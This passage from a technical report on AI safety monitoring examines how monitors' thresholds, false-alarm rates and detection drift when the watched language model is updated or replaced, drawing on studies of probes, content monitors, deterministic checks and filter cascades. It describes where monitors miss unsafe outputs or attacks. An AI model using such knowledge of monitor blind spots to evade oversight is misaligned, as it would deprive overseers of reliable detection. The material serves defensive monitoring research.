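Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee. They controlled the average false-alarm rate with conformal risk control, which matches the quantile rule, and also tried a stricter version that keeps the rate below its target for all but a small share of possible reference sets. Most of their monitors read text through a second model, so the results mainly concern content monitors.

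The tests used mathematics problems that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B had tried to solve, and two collections of harmful and harmless conversations. False alarms stayed within the limits in every test, but detection varied much more. The monitors caught nearly all the unsafe outputs in one collection of conversations, where the second model had been trained for that exact task, but less than 80% in the other. Risk control can keep a poor monitor from raising too many false alarms, but it can't improve the monitor's scores.

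Schirmer and colleagues can also use the method to limit the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor misses. This requires a labelled set of unsafe outputs, and the threshold then determines the number of false alarms. An operator can limit both misses and false alarms only if the monitor separates safe and unsafe outputs well enough.

In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) test the quantile rule more directly by swapping the model. (This is Prasanjit Dubey, not the Sunny Dubey who built the agent monitor.) Their system answers multiple-choice questions by returning every option that scores below a threshold, and a miss means the correct option scored above it. The arithmetic is the same as for false alarms. They aimed for a miss rate of 10% and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 100 correct answers.

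They then replaced a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters with one that had 0.5 billion. The average miss rate was 16.4% with a threshold set from the old model's scores and 9.9% with one set from the new model's scores, which matches the 10/101 that the rule predicts. The test measured missing answers rather than harm, but it shows that a new threshold can restore the predicted miss rate after a model swap. With only 100 questions, however, they could guarantee with high confidence only that the miss rate was below 17.5%.

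Dubey and Huo also explain how repeated recalibration can go wrong. If an operator sets 100 thresholds over time and each has an independent 5% chance of missing its target, the chance that at least one misses is 99.4%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the operator has to divide it among the recalibrations. With 20 recalibrations, each is allowed a 0.25% risk, and the minimum number of outputs needed for a 1% target rises from 299 to 597.

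Discarded attempts also use up some of this allowance, because otherwise an operator could draw new reference sets until one gave a convenient threshold. The operator should also choose the new model before drawing the reference outputs. If the operator uses the same outputs to pick the best of several models and to set its threshold, the chosen model will tend to look better than it is.

### What a new threshold restores

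After Shire and Kim reset the threshold using harmless prompts, their probes had false-positive rates between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cases from their first group of updates. Stored prompts and new ones from the same collection gave similar results. Another kind of probe, a small neural network, returned to between half and twice its target rate in all nine cases.

Detection didn't always recover. These are the shares of harmful prompts that the probe caught when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its first chat version, on two collections of prompts:

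| Prompts | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

The old threshold caught more harm only because it had become so loose that false alarms rose about tenfold or more. Once the false-positive rate was back at 1%, the probe caught 4.5 percentage points less than before the update on the first collection and 8.7 points less on the second. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

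Shire and Kim report these resets only for the first group of updates, in which no probe failed open. The effect of a reset can still be roughly estimated for the one update that cut detection by half, from Mistral's first chat version to its second. If scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.973 measured after the update implies that a threshold set at 1% false positives would catch about 66% of harmful prompts, up from 36.5% with the old threshold. The same assumptions give 70% before the update, so a new threshold would probably recover most of the loss.

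Refitting the baseline without resetting the threshold is riskier. Shire and Kim recomputed the mean and standard deviation of each activation but kept the old threshold. This worked reasonably well on a half-harmful set of prompts like the one used for training, with false positives at 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. On traffic that was 99% harmless, false positives rose to between 5 and 24 times the target, because the new averages no longer matched the mix of prompts the probe was trained on. A one-class monitor is trained on harmless outputs, so its baseline should be refitted on harmless outputs. With either kind of monitor, the operator should set the threshold after refitting the baseline.

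An operator who sets a different threshold for each response can reset them all at once. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes security detectors that developers retrain regularly. For each release, the developers convert the raw score into the share of harmless examples that would score at least as high. A rule such as "block at 0.1%, alert at 1%" can then stay the same when the raw scores change. But with 1,000 reference outputs, the 0.1% threshold depends on the single highest-scoring output.

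### When users do something new

A new threshold can fail immediately if the reference set doesn't cover what users do. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a content monitor that compares an email agent's replies with the messages it has read. The monitor is meant to catch replies that pass an attacker's instructions on to other agents. Xiao set the threshold so that at most three of 192 legitimate replies would raise an alarm, and none did.

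On 192 legitimate replies with new request wordings and new document formats, the monitor flagged 7.8% of those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 35.9% of those from GPT-6.1 Sol. With the stricter threshold, the monitor had also caught only one of Luna's 19 harmful replies, down from 11. In an earlier experiment, where both sets of legitimate replies used the same request wordings, the new threshold raised no false alarms. The 192 replies used for calibration came from only 24 request templates, so they contained far less information than 192 unrelated replies would have.

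Reference prompts that researchers write or select can also differ from what real users send. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false positives. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, a detector based on model activations flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat led to fewer false alarms, so the small size of the reference set doesn't explain the higher rates.

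One of their detectors is close to a metadata monitor. It measures perplexity over stretches of the prompt. The table shows what happened when they moved its threshold from Dolly to ToxicChat:

| Model | False positives, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 | 12.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% |
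| Mistral | 13.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna | 17.4% | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The ToxicChat threshold brought false positives back to about 5%, but it also caught fewer attacks on all four models. The Dolly threshold's better detection had depended on a higher false-positive rate than the operator had agreed to.

A small change in the threshold can also have a large effect on how many attacks of one kind a detector catches. When attacks added a certain kind of suffix to the prompt, the activation detector on Llama-2 caught 11% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. This 2.2-point difference is well within the scatter from repeatedly setting the same threshold in the watermark study. One operator could therefore miss most of these attacks while another, following the same procedure, catches them all.

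The choice of real traffic used to set thresholds also matters. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reset the thresholds on a second public collection of chats, which contained more suspicious-looking prompts. This kept false alarms on that collection at 1%, but the monitors missed more harmful requests. Of 344 harmful test requests, one monitor missed 270, up from 162, and another missed 330, up from 245.

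### Choosing the reference set

A reference set should be a random sample of the service's recent traffic, with enough examples of each common task and language. It also needs the harmless requests that are most likely to look suspicious, in about the proportion users send them. Including too many will set the threshold too high, so the monitor will miss more harm, while including too few will cause more false alarms than planned. Operators also need to protect the set from tampering, since anyone who can change it can move the threshold.

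Operators who chose metadata for privacy reasons may have no real prompts to sample, and they can't replay stored metadata through a new model. They could ask some users for permission to keep their prompts, or have staff write similar ones. But volunteers may not be typical users, and the results on Dolly suggest that prompts written by staff may be a poor substitute for real ones.

The operator could also recalibrate from live traffic by having a content monitor check each new answer before the service discards it. This method doesn't need stored prompts, but it puts the new model into use before its threshold is set, so the operator would have to rely on the content monitor for safety until then.

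### What each reset costs

The calculation itself costs almost nothing. Dubey's agent monitor takes 1.7 seconds to refit, compared with 68 seconds for a more conventional neural network. For a fixed probe, Shire and Kim need only one pass of 1,000 prompts through the new model. Generating and checking outputs takes much longer, as these invented figures show:

| Task | 1,000 short answers | 1,000 agent runs |
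|---|---|---|
| Generate the outputs, 20 at a time | 5 seconds each: 4 minutes | 5 minutes each: 4 hours |
| Have a person check them | 30 seconds each: 8 hours | 5 minutes each: 83 hours |
| Refit the monitor and set the threshold | Seconds | Seconds |

A team could recalibrate for short answers after every model update. For agents, the checking would take one person about two working weeks, which is too long if the model changes every month or without notice. A content monitor could do most of the checking, with people reviewing only the outputs it can't clearly classify and those with the highest metadata scores. The high-scoring outputs need the most careful review because they determine the threshold.

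An operator could also use fewer runs. Dubey's monitor needs at least 15 healthy runs for a baseline, but 15 are too few to meet even a 5% false-positive target on average. At the same five minutes each, 300 runs take 25 hours. That is just enough runs to meet a 1% target with 95% confidence, and only if the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among them.

Services that already label some of their traffic can reduce the extra labelling further. In Dubey and Huo's simulations, taking reference outputs from already-labelled traffic cut the extra labels needed over 20 resets from 21,000 to 1,000. Labels for an old model's outputs don't help with a new one, so this works best when the new model has already handled part of the traffic.

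Some updates don't require a reset. The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 cases when the target was 1%, and in six when the target was 5%. A health check can show which updates need a reset, but the operator should run the canary prompts after every update.

### A precedent from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical device software in advance. A company normally needs to make a new submission before it significantly changes the AI model in an authorised device. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan instead. The plan describes the expected changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without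 a new submission.

An operator could write a similar plan for a monitor. The plan might allow a new model version from the same vendor if no more than 20 of 1,000 fresh harmless outputs raise an alarm and the monitor catches at least half of the unsafe outputs in every category. If the new version fails, the operator keeps the old one. Setting these limits in advance would make it harder for the operator to accept a weak monitor under deadline pressure or to try new reference sets until one passes.

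Unlike a device company, which decides when to update its own model, an operator who rents a model may learn of a change only afterwards. The operator therefore needs a plan for the hours or weeks before recalibration is complete, such as sending all outputs to a content monitor or switching off an agent's riskiest tools. Switching vendors would need a fuller review than a version update, because a new threshold can't help if the monitor no longer ranks unsafe outputs above harmless ones.

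## Which monitors depend less on the model they watch?

A monitor depends less on the model it watches if its score comes from something that a new model doesn't change, such as tool results or a separate model's judgement. The alternatives to plain metadata differ in what they need from the watched model and in how much work it takes to replace that model.

| Monitor | What it uses | What the operator has to redo for a new model |
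|---|---|---|
| Metadata monitor | Length, timing, entropy, tool counts | The threshold, and often the baseline |
| Deterministic check | Tool results and the final answer | Usually nothing, if answers keep the same format |
| Content monitor | The text | Sometimes the threshold |
| Probe with anchor examples | Activations | One pass of the anchor examples, and probably the threshold |
| Relative metadata | Metadata, and the model's usual values | The usual values |

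### Checks with a right answer

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule to a run instead of comparing the run with normal behaviour. Dubey tested such checks on agents that had to compute a total from tool results. Suppose the tools return prices of $40, $25 and $18, and the agent reports a total of $93. The check adds up the prices, gets $83 and raises an alarm. It has no threshold, and its result doesn't depend on how many tokens the agent wrote. A second check, for coverage, compares the agent's tool calls with a list of the calls the task requires. It catches an agent that correctly adds two prices but never looks up the third.

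Here are the results for these checks and the statistical monitor on the same runs:

| | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check of totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Checks of totals and coverage | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which gave the checks an advantage on them. On 120 new runs with different tasks, the unchanged check of totals caught 54% of failures, and the two checks together caught 93%. Neither check flagged any of the 64 healthy runs.

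Llama 3.1 8B then attempted the same 120 tasks. Without any adjustment, the checks caught all 110 of its failures and flagged none of its ten healthy runs. This is strong evidence that the checks detect failures, but ten healthy runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since zero alarms in ten runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. A better reason to expect few false alarms is that a correct sum is correct whichever model produces it. However, the program has to find the total in the answer, so a model that formats its answers differently could cause errors.

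An even simpler check flags any run whose last step is empty or contains only a tool call. It caught all seven runs in which an agent silently gave up at high temperature, with no false alarms in the 30 runs tested. An operator could probably run it with only two pieces of metadata, the output length and the stop reason.

These checks work because a program can verify the answers to the tasks. A program can't determine from tool results whether an answer helps someone make a poison. An agent may also get every figure right and still email the salary list to the wrong person. The coverage check needs a list of required calls, which an operator can write for a fixed job such as processing invoices but not for open-ended user requests. Rules about actions, such as a ban on sending files outside the company, can also work on any model, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as unsafe.

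The check of totals also assumes that the tools return correct data. If an attacker changes a price from $40 to $400 and the agent adds up the prices correctly, the total passes. Another of Dubey's checks tests whether each result has a form that its tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted content, but a wrong number in the right format passes this check too. Catching the wrong price requires a second source for it.

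### Monitors that read the text

A content monitor that uses a separate, fixed model as its reader avoids one source of drift. If two models write the same answer to the same prompt, the reader gives both the same score. Token probabilities can differ between models even when the answer is the same, as Shapiro and colleagues' transfer test showed. But a new model may write in a different style, and the reader may be worse at judging text in that style.

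Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, tested this on written reasoning. Their monitor is a model with 4 billion parameters that reads another model's reasoning and judges whether a behaviour described in the prompt took place. They kept the threshold fixed and applied the monitor to two models whose reasoning it had not seen in training. The score is

100 × true-positive rate × true-negative rate,

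where the true-negative rate is the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that is right about 80% of both groups scores 64, and flagging cases at random scores at most 25.

| Behaviour | Main test | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a particular skill | 75.9 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 |
| Following instructions | 38.8 | 38.1 | 15.4 |

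The monitor did about as well on the new models for the first two behaviours. It was already weak on instruction following, and on GLM it scored lower than random flagging can. Like Sanna's accuracy figures, this score doesn't show whether the monitor ranked the cases badly or its threshold was in the wrong place. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 35.8 on the same cases, so the reasoning contained some usable evidence. The test on new models didn't include jailbreaks or privacy leaks, which are closer to what a safety monitor is for.

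A model that reasons more briefly could also make this monitor less accurate. When Yan and colleagues shortened the reasoning but kept its main steps, the average score over 11 behaviours fell from 69.6 to 65.5. Rewording the reasoning to weaken the relevant clues lowered the score to 63.5.

### When the reader is replaced

The reader is itself a model, and replacing it creates the same threshold problem. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studies an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers a hint. At each pause, a small model called the gate reads the transcript and scores how much the user needs a hint. Like a safety monitor, the gate compares its score with a threshold. For each of six gates, the researchers found the threshold that gave false alarms at 2% of the pauses where no hint was needed.

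| Gate | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Needed hints detected |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 70% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 69% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 66% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 55% |

All six gates read the same conversations, yet the highest threshold is 3.5 times the lowest. In the worst case, running Gemma-3-270M at another gate's threshold lowered its F1 by 28 points. Even with the right threshold, Gemma detected far fewer of the needed hints than RoBERTa did.

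Replacing a reader is still easier than replacing the monitored model. The operator can run the new reader on stored outputs without generating or checking new ones, because the text hasn't changed and its labels remain valid. An operator who runs the reader can also choose when to replace it, while one who rents it from a vendor may face unannounced updates to both models.

### Comparing activations with fixed examples

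An ordinary probe can't move between models because each model arranges its activations differently. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by comparing each output with a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. They run the anchors through every model and measure the angle between the new activations u and each anchor's activations v:

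angle = arccos[u · v / (|u| × |v|)].

A small invented example shows why this can help. Two models represent the same three prompts with two numbers each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New prompt | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe that flags prompts with a positive first number would flag the new prompt on model A but not on model B. The new prompt is at 45 degrees to each anchor in both models, so a probe that uses the angles gives it the same score. The number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, so the models can also differ in size.

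For safety monitoring, the researchers used 600 anchors and six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Another model labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The last column below uses the probe that transferred best among the other models. The operator can choose this probe without labels from the new model.

| Prompts and measure | Trained on the same model | Trained on another model, average | Best source model |
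|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, AUROC | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat, AUROC | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| BeaverTails, unsafe answers caught at 10% false positives | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat, unsafe answers caught at 10% false positives | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

Ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had an average AUROC of 0.497, so the anchors help. But detection still drops substantially, even with the false-positive rate held at exactly 10% on the new model. These results don't show what would happen if an operator kept the old threshold.

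Some transfers also failed. The anchored probe scored 0.429, worse than chance, when transferred from Mistral to Llama on BeaverTails. On GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model from outside the original six, transferred probes scored 0.575 on BeaverTails and 0.669 on Toxic-chat, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.852 and 0.731. The BeaverTails figures for GPT-OSS are uncertain because only 1.5% of its answers were unsafe.

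Anchors worked better for small updates. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse more. Average AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.042 for anchored probes, depending on the model and update. An operator would still have to check the threshold, because it can fail while AUROC stays stable, as it did for Shire and Kim's probes.

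### Training on several models

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, studied the same problem in detectors of factual and other errors. They trained four existing kinds of detector on activations from two families of models and tested them on a third. Average AUROC was between 0.498 and 0.518, which is about chance. When the model stayed the same and only the type of task changed, these detectors scored 0.637 to 0.680. The change of model therefore seems to have caused most of the loss in performance, although the two tests also used different training data.

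Deng and colleagues' own detector, CHORD, divides the activations from several layers and tokens into blocks and learns from the relations between blocks. During training, it holds out one of the source models as if it were new and favours changes that also improve detection on that model. Across eight models and seven sets of tasks, CHORD had an average AUROC of 0.804. With ordinary training, which holds out no model, the average was 0.727, only slightly above the 0.715 of the best method that needed no training. Holding out a model during training might also help metadata monitors, but Deng and colleagues tested it only on activations.

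Perplexity, one of their simplest comparisons, is more useful to someone without access to activations. It is calculated from the token probabilities of the answer and, with no training, had an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 on every model. It beat all four trained detectors after the change of model, just as Goldshtein and colleagues' simple baseline beat LOS-Net. An untrained measurement has no learned rule that a change of model could make less accurate, but it still needs a threshold for each model.

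### Length relative to the usual answer

A monitor could make metadata relative in a similar way, for example by dividing an answer's length by the average length of the same model's answers to that kind of prompt. It isn't clear whether anyone has tested this across a change of model. Villani and colleagues' entropy score is similar, but they didn't test a fixed threshold across models.

In this invented example, the new model's ordinary answers are twice as long as the old model's, and it has also learned to explain its refusals. Lengths are in tokens, and the monitor flags answers more than twice as long as usual.

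| Answer | Old length | Old usual length | Old ratio | New length | New usual length | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal set of instructions | 240 | 240 | 1.0 | 480 | 480 | 1.0 |
| Short fact, plus private data nobody asked for | 150 | 60 | 2.5 | 300 | 120 | 2.5 |
| Compliance with a harmful request | 200 | 20 | 10.0 | 400 | 250 | 1.6 |

The ratio classifies the first two answers correctly on both models. A fixed length limit couldn't flag the private data without also flagging the normal instructions. But the monitor misses the third answer on the new model, because that model usually answers a harmful request with a long refusal. Relative length corrects for a model that writes more in general, but it doesn't help if refusals and harmful answers become similar in length.

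The monitor also needs the prompt's type. In some products this is already recorded, because users press a button marked "summarise" or "translate". Otherwise something has to read the prompt, and the monitor no longer uses metadata alone. Sending the same prompt several times and comparing the answers would avoid the need to identify its type, but a model that complies every time would look normal.

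Relative length might require fewer reference outputs than setting a new threshold for each kind of prompt. If lengths have a standard deviation of 60 tokens, 25 answers are enough to estimate the average to within about 24 tokens. A separate 1% threshold for each kind of prompt would need at least 99 answers per kind. The reduction depends on the ratios having the same spread on the new model as on the old one, which the operator would have to check.

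### Using metadata to decide what to read

These results suggest using different monitors for different failures. Deterministic checks suit tasks with verifiable answers, and content monitors suit harmful text. Operators who have the model's weights can also use anchored probes. Metadata can catch loops and repeated errors directly, and for other failures it can be used to select outputs for a monitor that needs more compute.

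In the customer-service example, the threshold of 2.2 flagged 495 of 9,900 harmless outputs and 60 of 100 unsafe ones. Suppose a content monitor catches 80% of the unsafe outputs it reads and flags 1% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. The third row assumes a looser filter that sends 20% of harmless outputs and 80% of unsafe ones to the content monitor.

| What the content monitor reads | Outputs read | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms |
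|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 80 | 99 |
| Outputs above 2.2 | 555 | 48 | 5 |
| Outputs above a looser threshold | 2,060 | 64 | 20 |
| Outputs above 2.2, after a new model lowers every score by 0.6 | 134 | 28 | 1 |

The filter saves most of the reading but loses 32 of the 80 detections. A looser threshold recovers half of those. The operator can accept the extra false alarms because each one adds only one reading. In the last row, the content monitor works as well as before, but the whole system catches far less because the filter passes on fewer unsafe outputs.

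Dubey simulated a similar arrangement for agents, using artificial measurements instead of real runs. When the judge was assumed to detect 90% of failures, the filter used 8% of the calls needed to judge every step and kept 82% of the detections. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which detected only 55% of failures. With the measured rates, the filter used 6% of the calls but kept only 43% of the detections. One likely reason is that a judge that reads every step gets several chances to notice a lasting failure. At 55% each time, three independent attempts would detect 91% of such failures.

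How the monitors are combined matters too. Gemini, acting as the judge, caught every run in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted content, while Dubey's statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted runs in the same data. If Gemini had to confirm each of the statistical monitor's alarms, it would dismiss most of the correct ones about corruption. Letting either monitor raise an alarm keeps those detections, but the operator then gets both monitors' false alarms.

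The time saved also depends on how long the filter takes to run. Talukder and Haque's gate reduced calls to the model that wrote the hints by a factor of 7.6. When that model was small, total running time fell only by a factor of 1.4, because the gate took up most of that time. A metadata filter that runs in less than a millisecond avoids this problem.

The operator can find out what the filter misses by sending the content monitor a random sample of the outputs the filter lets through. In the example, 40 unsafe outputs per 10,000 score below the threshold before the model change and 65 afterwards. With a 5% sample, the content monitor would find about 48 of them in 300,000 outputs before the change and 78 after it, a noticeable rise. This works only if unsafe outputs are fairly common. In the earlier service with ten unsafe outputs in a million, the same sample would require 50,000 extra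 readings a day and find one missed output about every six days, so the operator would still need canary prompts.
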